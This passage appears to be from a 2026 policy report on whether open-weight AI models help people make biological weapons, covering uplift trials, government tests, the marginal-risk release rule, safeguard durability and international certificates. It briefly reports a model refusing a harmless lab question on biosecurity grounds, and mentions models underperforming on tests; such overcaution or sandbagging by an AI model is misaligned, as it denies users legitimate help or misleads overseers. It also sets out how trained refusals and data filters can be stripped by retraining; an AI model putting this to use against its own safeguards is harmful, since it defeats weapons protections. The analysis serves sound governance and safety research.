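Today's models would probably help more than those in the trial, which were all at least a year old by the autumn of 2026. If open models trail closed ones by less than a year, the best open models have already overtaken the trial's models in general ability. AI companies are also testing models that can direct laboratory equipment. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exercise in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out as much of a simulated laboratory workflow as it could by itself. If robots take over more of the handling, a novice's lack of manual skill will be less of a barrier. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis arguing that people already overrate this barrier, because current models can guide a user accurately through recovering a live virus. Even with accurate guidance, though,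 the novices in Massachusetts would still have had to carry out the laboratory work successfully.

Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Chan and colleagues expect users with some university biology to gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and spot mistakes. Someone with that training and a motive to do harm could be more dangerous than most participants in these trials.

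| Study | Participants | Task | Internet-only group? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Biology problems on a computer | Yes | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Gupta and colleagues | Non-experts with some education | Written attack plans | Yes | Material uplift only for radiological weapons |
| Reflection AI | 20 | Written plan to recreate a virus | No | Most scored zero, one Kimi K3 user scored 56 |
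| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory work | Yes | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |

No large public laboratory trial appears to have tested a current-generation open-weight model. A government that says these models give no serious help with biological weapons is therefore relying on evidence from older models and on weak statistics, as is a critic who says they do.

### What governments have tested

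The US and British governments have published much more about open models' hacking abilities than about their abilities in biology. In July, UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 a simulated company network to attack, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The agencies' published assessment doesn't cover biology.

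CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI says its November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered a similar range. Natural science questions overlap with what a weapon maker needs to know, but they aren't designed to measure that knowledge.

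CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) comes closest to addressing biological weapons. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and recorded how often it answered and in how much detail. It answered more of them than the American models and fewer than the other Chinese ones. But the test measures "compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a detailed answer scores the same whether or not it is correct. CAISI also tested only the version that Z.ai released, without removing the model's trained refusals.

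Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026.

| Model | Tester | Hacking result | Biology published |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Included in the overall estimate of 8 months behind | General science only |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | 5 months behind on short tasks, further on a long attack | None |
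| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Similar to a closed model 4 months older | Willingness to answer, not accuracy |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | 4 to 7 months behind | None |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Well behind the best American models | None |

Neither institute appears to have published a test of Alibaba's popular Qwen models. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, has tested nine of them. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT assessed 15 Chinese models in July 2025 and rated nine of the 15 as medium-risk, but it doesn't name the model in most of its results.

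CAISI's mandate includes weapons, so it may well have run biology tests that it hasn't published. It would have a good reason to keep them secret, because a would-be weapon maker could use a public ranking to choose which model to download. But SecureBio has published comparisons for years and now keeps all its scores on a public dashboard. A commercial rival published more in Beam's technical report about Chinese open models' knowledge of pathogens than CAISI or AISI has.

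### Why the lag in hacking may not apply to biology

AISI measured the lag by matching each open model with a closed one that had performed about as well and counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2 equalled closed models released four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks, and on the long simulated attack it equalled one released almost seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so it has narrowed. AISI warns that this doesn't predict how soon open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

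Estimates of the general lag between open and closed models depend on what counts as catching up. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) reports that Epoch AI put it at about four months. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of its data and counted an open model as level if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of those samples, which is a generous standard. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by three months in early December.

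AISI says that its hacking results support no conclusions about other abilities, and there are several reasons to take this seriously. The figures therefore don't establish that governments would have about half a year between the first closed model that is dangerous in biology and the first open one.

Hacking gives a model quick feedback. It can try an attack, see whether the program crashes, and try again thousands of times. Developers can train models on this feedback, and those with the most computing power can do the most training. A biology experiment takes days or weeks and happens outside the computer, so extra computing power may give less of an advantage. Much of the relevant biological knowledge is also in published papers, which every developer can use for training.

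In August 2025, open models were six to ten months behind on hacking, but on OpenAI's biology questions gpt-oss was 1.2 points behind the company's best closed model. If that pattern still holds, there may be almost no warning time between closed models gaining biological knowledge and open models matching it. The warning time could be longer for long scientific projects, where open models remain far behind on Amazon's tests.

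A test can also become too easy to show a lag. On CAISI's set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%. The two models are far apart at hacking, and they may be far apart at difficult biology too, despite their similar scores on this test.

Even if closed models are more capable, the best model available to someone they refuse to help may already be an open one. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher and a colleague asked several models a harmless question about preparing patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The colleague, a specialist, scored the answers. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did best, with 85%, while the older Claude Opus 5 got 75%. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. One question marked by one person proves little about quality, but it does show that the most capable model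 isn't always the most helpful.

### The marginal-risk rule

Reflection AI rated Beam's effect on both biological and chemical weapons as "Limited". Under its framework, this means that Beam does not materially change the balance between attackers and defenders, or materially expand the threat, compared with similar open-weight models. Beam led the pathogen test and beat the specialists on all four knowledge tests, but other open models had similar scores, so the biological rating is correct under the company's framework.

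The rule compares each release with the best open model already available, so the baseline rises whenever a better model is released. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the best open model scores 40 on a test of hazardous biological ability, and that a government treats any rise of less than 5 points as immaterial. Ten developers then publish models one after another, each scoring 2 points higher than the last. Every release passes, even though the best open model's score has risen from 40 to 60 by the end.

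The rule would have stopped a single developer from raising the total from 40 to 60 in one step, but ten developers can raise it just as far without any of them making a material difference. In general, if the rule permits steps smaller than some limit, enough releases can raise the total by any amount, and the limit affects only how many releases that takes.

Small increases are even harder to detect on real tests. Reflection AI's pathogen test has 100 questions, so a 2-point increase means two more correct answers. At a score of around 60%, chance in the choice of questions alone creates a variation of about 5 points either way. Testing two models on the same questions makes the comparison more precise, but rarely enough to detect a 2-point difference. A careful evaluator would correctly report no significant increase after each of ten 2-point increases in a row.

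The baseline may also include models that nobody has cleared as safe to release. Reflection AI compared Beam with Kimi K3, which Moonshot released without publishing any test of whether it could help someone make weapons. If Kimi K3 was too dangerous to release, Beam's rating rests on a comparison with a model that should not have been available.

### How two rivals can share a moving baseline

Now suppose that the ten developers are alternately American and Chinese. The numbers are again only illustrative.

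| Release | Country | Best open model before | New model | Rise over the best open model | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | 40 | 42 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | China | 42 | 44 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | United States | 44 | 46 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | China | 46 | 48 | 2 | 8 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 10 | China | 58 | 60 | 2 | 20 |

Before each release from their own country, the American and Chinese governments can each truthfully say that anyone can already download a model from the other country that is only 2 points weaker. Each country has contributed 10 of the 20 points, but neither ever has to admit to adding more than 2.

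Companies already do something like this. Reflection AI, an American developer, used a Chinese model as its main comparison. Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills with those of another Chinese model, but could just as well have used an American one. The next Chinese developer to test its model on dangerous pathogens can point out that Beam, an American model, already scores 61%.

The marginal-risk rule most favors companies that always trail the leaders. If Mistral stays slightly behind them, its marginal risk will be close to zero however capable its models are, and France will never have to stop a release.

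How much each country's restraint would achieve depends on whether developers use each other's releases. If Chinese developers would have reached 60 without learning from American models, American restraint would have delayed the result very little. If each developer builds on the last one's weights or trains on its outputs, each release makes the next one easier, and a country that stopped releasing models would slow progress in both. Developers do build on each other's published models, but nobody has measured how much this speeds up the development of dangerous abilities.

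### The defence of the rule

The best argument for the rule is that it makes the decision depend on what a release would change. If a would-be weapon maker can already download an equally good model, withholding another protects nobody and deprives hospitals, universities and small companies of a model that may be cheaper or, like Beam, more likely to refuse dangerous requests than most of its rivals.

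Defenders can also argue that a 20-point rise in test scores doesn't imply an equal rise in danger. In the Massachusetts trial, models that did well on written biology tests did not measurably increase completed work. If the hard part is obtaining materials and handling them competently, open models' scores could rise from 40 to 60 without changing the number of people who can make a weapon. Reflection AI uses a version of this argument when it cites real-world obstacles to misuse as a reason for a "Limited" rating.

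This answers people who treat every rise in a score as a rise in danger, but it doesn't justify continuing to move the baseline. If the scores don't track danger, they can't be used to show that a release is safe either. If they track it roughly, the total increase matters more than the latest step, because the weapon maker benefits from all 20 points.

A government could keep the rule for single releases and add a second comparison with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model on 1 January 2026. In the illustrative case, the third release, at 46, would exceed a 5-point limit measured from the starting score of 40. Exceeding the limit could trigger a laboratory trial instead of a ban. The trial would test whether the accumulated increase had made any practical difference, which none of the ten separate comparisons would have required. The third developer would object, with some justification,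 that it had added no more than either of the first two.

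## Whether safeguards survive the release of weights

According to Özcan and colleagues, people can remove a model's trained-in refusals once they have its weights, and thousands of such altered models are already on Hugging Face. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that refusal training is often a "wrapper" that leaves the underlying abilities in place. A lasting protection therefore has to change what the model knows or how easily it can learn. Developers can try to do this by leaving hazardous material out of the training data or by training the model to resist harmful modification later. In experiments, the best versions of both methods outlast earlier protections, but someone with suitable data could probably undo the best-known example for less than $100 of computing.

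### Leaving hazardous material out

In data filtering, a developer decides which subjects to exclude, checks every training document for them, discards the matches and trains a model from scratch on the rest. If the filter works, the model can provide little useful help with a weapon even when it doesn't refuse the request. The developer has to filter the data before training, because doing it later would mean paying to train the model again. A government that wants a filtered model therefore has to ask for one long before release.

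The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, using filtered data for some and unfiltered data for others.

To find hazardous documents, the researchers compiled a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents on biology relevant to weapons. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. The strict filter discarded the rest. A milder version used a small language model to review flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those the model classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

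The researchers then tested the models on biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, compared with 25% for guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and also ran a version in which the model could not compare the choices. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading ability.

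To test whether the protection would last, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on the kind of material they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Protections added to finished models usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as these alternatives. Further training on Wikipedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, which matters because many users retrain models for innocent reasons.

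Filtering can also achieve much less. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at Anthropic to filter out material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed only a third of the model's advantage over guessing. It caused no significant loss on other subjects, but a stricter filter would have started to weaken the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. The researchers left the filter's durability to later work.

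### Finer filters and removable knowledge

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a more precise filter that removes individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents, so that a model can still learn from the rest of a page. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for weapons knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filter had a larger effect on larger models.

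Filters also make mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier in the *Deep Ignorance* study caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. If a training set held a million hazardous documents, such a classifier would miss 20,000, nearly as many as O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to restore the filtered knowledge.

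Shilov and colleagues tried to reduce the harm from labelling mistakes by setting aside a small part of the model for the unwanted subject. During training, documents labelled as hazardous can change only that part, which the developer deletes at the end. Unlabelled hazardous documents mostly affect the same part, so deleting it also removes much of what the model learned from them. The researchers tested this on biology, using a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general knowledge, the model knew less biology than filtered models did, but reaching that level took about 6% more computing. The removal was no more durable than strict filtering, since the model relearned the biology after 92 million tokens of further training in both cases.

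*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) puts each sensitive subject, including virology and nuclear physics, in its own removable module. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, removing a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data. A developer could publish the weights without the virology module and give vaccine researchers access to the complete model on its own servers. This would suit the proposals for tiered access, and the developer would have to train only one model. But Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge with only about half a million tokens, and they expect someone with more data or computing power to recover part of it.

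### The price of undoing a filter

The *Deep Ignorance* models resisted 300 million tokens of training, but that much training is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) treats it as roughly the amount needed to recover what the models had lost. The paper puts the computing cost of one such run at about $50, and in any case under $100. This less favourable estimate comes partly from the AI Security Institute, which helped to develop the filtering method and where several of the researchers also work.

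The estimate assumes that the person already has suitable text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues think this could be the main obstacle. The test and dataset they used cost their developers more than $200,000, and dangerous material would be harder to collect than this fairly harmless substitute. The difficulty of collecting it would probably stop a novice working alone, but is much less likely to stop a group with a trained biologist or a state that already has the material.

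Maiwald and colleagues directly measured the cost of undoing data filtering in protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They left viral proteins out of the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The larger models lost more of their ability to make predictions about viruses but very little of their ability with other proteins. The researchers then restored the lost performance by training on the missing sequences, which took at most about $80 of computing for the largest model and less for the smaller ones.

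Open biology models can be retrained on data their developers left out, since many viral sequences are in public databases. The developers of Evo 2, an American open model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. Chan and colleagues describe how other researchers got around this protection by training the model on human viruses, though the altered model had only a modest ability to recognise dangerous variants. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, also warn about relying on data filtering for models that anyone can modify.

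### Training a model to resist modification

In the second approach, developers assume that somebody will try to retrain the model and prepare it to resist. With a method called TAR, the developer briefly trains a copy of the model on harmful material and measures how harmful the copy has become. The developer then adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less, and repeats the process with many different attacks. A newer method, SEAM, alters the model so that training it to do harm also weakens its general abilities.

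These methods have a poor record. O'Brien and colleagues decided against using TAR because in earlier tests it had often failed to resist retraining and had damaged the model's fluency and other abilities. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examined both TAR and SEAM. A developer can simulate only the attacks it thinks of, and an attacker who has the weights can keep trying others.

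A more promising version begins during the model's original training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, again used medicine as the stand-in. They first filtered out the most medical documents, a fifth of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that changed the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Ordinary training then resumed so that the model could keep learning everything else.

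Undoing this protection in the largest model, which has about 1 billion parameters, would take 2.09 million tokens of medical text, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone. The advantage over filtering grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in this one. The model's general performance changed little, although it lost some knowledge of biology. Even after further training restored its ability to predict medical papers, it did worse on medical questions than a model protected only by filtering.

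Even with the twentyfold improvement, 2.09 million tokens is only about 1.5 million words, or some fifteen to twenty books. A person could collect that much medical text in an afternoon. For weapons, the protection would again depend mostly on how hard the right material was to find.

| Study | Largest model | Subject removed | Further training that undid the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology relevant to weapons | About 300 million tokens, by Maiwald and colleagues' reading |
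| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 92 million tokens, against 13 million for knowledge removed after training |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion (protein model) | Viral proteins | $47 to $79 of computing |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | 2.09 million tokens, against 0.10 million for filtering alone |

The amounts vary so widely partly because the researchers defined recovery differently. Some required the model to answer questions, while others required only that it predict specialist text as well as an unfiltered model. If a government quoted one of these figures without saying how the researchers measured recovery, other states would learn little from it.

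### Text from the user, and knowledge by inference

A model whose training data was filtered to remove hazardous information can still use that information when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts. Anyone who downloads a model can connect it to a search engine, which can supply much of what the developer left out of the training data.

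O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with access to a search engine may add little, because the user could do the same search and read the same page. This is fair for simple facts. But a novice may not understand a specialist paper, and a model that can explain it and apply it to a particular problem gives help that a search engine doesn't.

Another technique, circuit breaking, partly fills this gap. The developer trains a finished model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing. Models with this protection did badly on the 1,000 questions even when given the abstracts. But circuit breaking was much less durable than filtering, and no combination of the two withstood a person who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

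Capable models may also infer information that was removed from their training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from a few French phrases quoted in the English documents it was trained on. A model that has learned virology, chemistry and laboratory methods might likewise reconstruct a procedure that was absent from its training data. A developer could remove those subjects too, but that would make the model useless to many scientists.

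The experiments so far give some reason for optimism that larger models don't infer what was filtered out of their training data. If they did, the difference between filtered and unfiltered models should shrink as the models grow, but Roland and colleagues found that it widened, up to 5 billion parameters. However, they measured how well models predict text. A model that predicts virology papers badly might still reach an answer if it could reason for an hour and check its work with software.

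The *Deep Ignorance* models are also tiny by current standards. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters. The *Deep Ignorance* models had not learned to follow instructions, while Reflection AI had Beam practise tasks more than 100 million times after its initial training. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether filtering survives that kind of training or lasts in a model of Kimi's size.

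### Which developers use these methods

American developers report the most filtering. OpenAI says it filtered the training data of its open-weight model gpt-oss, and Google and Meta have also mentioned removing harmful content. According to EleutherAI's blog post about the *Deep Ignorance* study, no developer that reports filtering has described its method, how much content it removed or what effect this had.

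gpt-oss was among the thirteen open models that beat the specialists on Reflection AI's pathogen test, which suggests that its filter was narrow or not very effective. OpenAI may have removed more specific knowledge about weapons that this test doesn't cover.

Reflection AI filtered Beam's training data for duplicates, personal information and content unsuitable for work. It plans to filter future models' training data for particular harms too, so Beam's protection against weapons requests comes mainly from training it to refuse them.

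China's official AI Safety Governance Framework advises developers to remove sensitive weapons knowledge before training. The clearest sign that a company has done something similar is Moonshot's removal of hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on the company's own test. This at least shows that a developer can leave such material out of a very large model and still release a leading one. Moonshot does not appear to have reported how much retraining would restore the missing skill, and no leading Chinese developer seems to have published a comparable result for weapons.

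When Özcan and colleagues reviewed developers' practices in July 2025, Mistral had published only a framework for moderating users' inputs. Its later moderation model, Shieldstral, doesn't change the information stored in a chatbot either. The company doesn't appear to have reported filtering weapons information out of Large 4's training data.

No leading developer in the three countries appears to have announced using TAR, SEAM or suppression during training in a flagship open model. This is understandable for suppression, which Glarou and Jaggi published only in November. Filtering has been a tested method for more than a year and takes little computing power, so a developer that doesn't use it should be able to explain why. It might say that it fears losing customers in biology and medicine, where a filtered model would be less useful.

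### What a government could truthfully say

A government could make a fairly strong statement about an open model built like those in *Deep Ignorance*: that the developer removed documents on named subjects before training, that the model then scored no better than chance on a named test, and that a stated amount of further training did not raise its score to that of an unfiltered model. These claims describe actions and measurements, and together they would be good evidence of reasonable care. For chemical weapons, however, there is hardly any published evidence on how long the protection lasts.

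Testers can report that the attacks they tried on a model failed, but not that the model is unable to help make a weapon. When the University of Oxford (2025) announced the *Deep Ignorance* results, Casper said the study's model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That goes too far, because *Deep Ignorance* cautions that stronger attacks might succeed.

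A government also shouldn't rely much on how few people could undo the protection. Most would-be weapon makers can't retrain a language model, but if one person does it and uploads the altered weights, everyone else can download them for free. The government's statement about the original model would still be true, but anyone looking for help with a weapon would use the altered one.

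## What a government could certify and what others could check

A truthful statement about one model tells other governments little about a country's releases as a whole. To reassure them, a government could sign one of three certificates:

- a no-assistance certificate, stating that none of the country's open-weight models helps anyone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons;
- a tested-release certificate, stating that no developer in the country published a model without passing a stated test;
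- a reasonable-measures certificate, stating that the government took reasonable measures to prevent such help.

### No model helps anyone make weapons

Other states would most like a government to certify that no model published by its companies and universities assists with weapons, but a careful government can't sign that. It would need test results for every one of those models, including specialised biology tools as well as chatbots, on every kind of weapon. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 such biology tools in 76 countries. The surveyors assessed 57 leading ones in detail, and 61.5% of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

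Even if the models passed every test, one of them could still give a weapon maker real help, and a single such case would prove the certificate false.

The certificate is also unlikely to remain true of derivative models. Moonshot's extra training more than doubled Kimi K3's score on a hacking test within months, and a similar gain in biology could make a certificate signed in July false by November. A user may not even need to change the weights, since Chan and colleagues note that agent software can get a biological AI system to give help that the underlying model would restrict.

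A government could exclude derivatives from its certificate, but the certificate would then not cover the altered models that a weapon maker is most likely to use. The government would also have to decide which derivatives count as its own. If a French start-up retrained Kimi K3, the French and Chinese governments could each say that the other was responsible for the result.

### Every release passed a stated test

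For a tested-release certificate, a government would publish a list of its developers' releases, the test, the pass mark and each model's score. It would identify each model by a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. A useful entry would also include the model's score after testers had trained away its refusals.

Other states could prove this certificate false by finding a release missing from the list, or by repeating a test and getting a clearly different result. Omissions would be easy to spot, since developers publish weights to attract users. The government would need to limit the list to models above a certain size or ability, because people upload small variants of existing models all the time.

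The certificate stays true after people release altered versions of the model, because it covers only weights with the original fingerprint. But it becomes less informative as people find better ways to retrain those weights. An expiry date would help. After a year, the government could test the same weights again with the newest methods and, if the model failed, withdraw the certificate and warn companies that sell DNA.

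The main weakness is that a government could choose a test that every model passes, which would make its certificate true but useless. Other states can judge whether the test is too easy only if they know what it measures and where the pass mark is.

### The government took reasonable measures

A certificate that a government has taken reasonable measures corresponds to a duty of conduct. The evidence for it would be laws, budgets, test records, requests that developers delay a release, and prosecutions. Britain already reports to its parliament in a similar way on chemical weapons. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* covers the declarations, inspections and licences through which the country carries out the chemical weapons treaty.

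A memo showing that officials had seen a bad test result and ignored it would prove this certificate false, but an attack alone would not. Foreign governments rarely see such memos unless someone leaks them or a court orders their disclosure.

Derivatives don't make the certificate false if the government took foreseeable retraining into account before the release. But a government that signs a certificate every year is accountable for how it responds to what it has learned since the last one. If a dangerous derivative appeared in March, taking no action on the next release in June would be hard to call reasonable.

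| Certificate | Supporting evidence | What would prove it false | After derivatives appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | Passed tests, which can never be enough | One person who got real help | Can become false at any time |
| Tested release | List of releases, test, pass mark and scores | A missing release, or a result that others can't reproduce | Stays true but becomes less informative |
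| Reasonable measures | Laws, spending, test records and refusals | Proof that officials ignored a known danger | Stays true if officials planned for retraining |

A government could sign both of the certificates it can honestly support, one reporting test results and the other describing its measures. Other states could check the test results and read what the government does when a model fails.

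### How states check each other now

States already make comparable statements about weapons and money, and some of these arrangements work much better than others.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no organisation to carry it out, only a support office with four staff positions. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), members agreed to report every year on their laboratories, disease outbreaks, laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. The listed topics don't include AI models. In the year with the most reports, 113 of the 189 members sent one. The Unit's web page, *CBM Report Submissions*, gives the public access to a report only if the government that sent it has agreed.

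These reports have provided little reassurance. In *BWC Confidence Building Measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues list as problems low participation, doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate, and a lack of analysis. The Soviet Union, an original party to the convention, ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining.

Negotiations on a binding agreement to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) stopped in 2001. A new working group holds its last scheduled session from 7 to 11 December 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by late August, delegates had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5% of a draft. But the draft would only set up another group to discuss verification, and delegates were still arguing over whether the outcome could be legally binding.

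Chemical weapons have a much stronger system. Each year, members declare relevant chemicals and factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists the United States, China and France among the 72 states that met the March 2026 deadline for declaring the previous year's activities. Inspectors visit factories to check the declarations and make sure nobody there is producing the most dangerous chemicals. India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention gets at least 24 hours' notice of inspections at the most sensitive sites and 120 hours at the least sensitive.

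Syria shows how a government can defeat this system for years. It joined the convention in 2013 and declared its weapons, but the former regime withheld information about the size of its programme. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) lists 26 problems with the Syrian declarations, of which only seven have been resolved. Inspectors may still need to visit more than 100 sites. In January 2026, they went to a military base to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders that might count as chemical weapons. Syrian officials told them that the cylinders had left the base a month earlier, reportedly for destruction in a scrapyard.

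Nobody can make a published model disappear like that, because thousands of people may hold copies. Any government can also download a suspicious model and examine it right away, without an invitation. By contrast, the OPCW's director-general told members that the secretariat could not act on its own initiative over alleged chemical attacks in Sudan.

Under Resolution 1540, states report on their laws and controls to a Security Council committee. The committee's experts enter the information in a standard table, but they don't use it to measure compliance. They visit a country only when it invites them. This process is a good way to find out whether a country has a law against helping weapon makers, but it provides almost no evidence of whether anyone enforces that law.

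The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, does examine enforcement. Experts from other member countries visit a country, review its laws and how well they work in practice, and publish grades. Countries with serious failings can end up on a public list that makes foreign banks wary of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal to use this peer review as a model for overseeing AI computing, partly because it needs no formal treaty.

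Peer reviewers have been willing to criticise powerful countries. In 2016 they gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on identifying who really owns a company. Congress passed a law on ownership about four years later, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. Peer review of AI precautions would probably likewise lead to embarrassing reports, slow improvement and some backsliding.

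| Arrangement | What governments provide | Who checks | An equivalent for open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yearly reports, often missing | Nobody | A form about national models |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yearly declarations | International inspectors | A list of test results that outsiders repeat |
| Resolution 1540 | Reports on laws and controls | Experts, mostly from documents | A table of AI laws |
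| Money-laundering reviews | Laws, records and access to officials | Experts from other countries | Foreign experts who grade a government's precautions |

The chemical weapons system is the best model for a tested-release certificate, and money-laundering reviews are the best model for a reasonable-measures one.

### Research on verification is mostly about computing power

Most recent proposals for checking AI agreements would verify how countries use computer chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of checks, through which a country would account for all its large-scale AI computing. Checking chip use is sensible for agreements that limit training, because leading models need thousands of expensive chips, which few companies can make.

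Ansari reviews 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and finds that the ones a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips, are the least mature. Ansari cites one estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

Even perfect records of computing power wouldn't show whether a model can help with a nerve agent. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations and requiring approval for those above 10^22. Undoing a safety filter takes far fewer operations. Retraining a model with 49 billion active parameters, such as Mistral Large 4, on 300 million tokens would use about 9 × 10^19, less than 1% of the approval threshold. Scher and colleagues designed their limits to stop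 superintelligence, and a government couldn't use them to support a certificate about weapons assistance.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) acknowledges that a model's abilities are hard to verify from facts about its training, and that testing the finished model is more useful. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, break such testing into three problems. Examiners have to know that they are testing the right model, both sides have to protect their secrets, and the test has to measure what matters. Scher and Thiergart think that results reported only by the developers themselves provide "very little confidence".

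Publishing the weights largely solves the first two problems. An examiner can check a file's fingerprint to confirm it is the right one, and the developer no longer needs to keep the weights secret. It is still as hard as before to determine whether the test measures what matters.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no measurement of danger equivalent to the one inspectors used under a 1987 missile treaty. American inspectors had to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside. They measured the neutrons coming from the warheads, and any trained expert could confirm the reading. With AI, two laboratories that test the same published weights should get nearly the same score, but they may still disagree about whether 60% on a biology test is dangerous.

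Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* a trade-off between how easily states can verify a condition and how accurately it reflects the risk. Finke was writing about when to relax limits on AI, but the same trade-off applies to tests of whether a model can assist with weapons. Anyone can repeat a multiple-choice test in a day, but few countries could repeat a laboratory trial, which reveals much more about the danger.

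### Outsiders can repeat the tests, but too late

A foreign examiner has to ask the developer for access to a closed model. The developer can see the questions, choose which version to provide and end the access at any time. The examiner can download an open-weight model and test it in private for as long as necessary. The examiner can also retrain the model, which is the best defence against a model that performs worse on tests than it could, whether by accident or because its developer trained it to.

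A government that promotes open models has an advantage because other countries can check its claims about them more easily than any claim about Claude or GPT. The United States could tell China exactly how Amazon's Ergo scored, and Chinese experts could confirm the score without American permission.

If Chinese experts found after the release of Ergo's weights that the model could help someone make a nerve agent, Amazon could not recall it. Outsiders would have more trouble finding such a problem in a closed model, but the developer could fix it for every user the same day.

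Repeating the tests after release still has some value. It can show that a certificate was false, give DNA suppliers and police an early warning, and affect how much other states trust the next certificate. A government that expects others to repeat its tests also has a strong reason to do them properly.

Repeating the tests before publication would be better, and this may be easier for open models than for closed ones, because a company that will soon publish its weights gives up little by showing them to foreign examiners first. The main danger is a leak, because a leaked model that then failed the test would already be public. The examiners could reduce that danger by working at a secure site that both governments trust.

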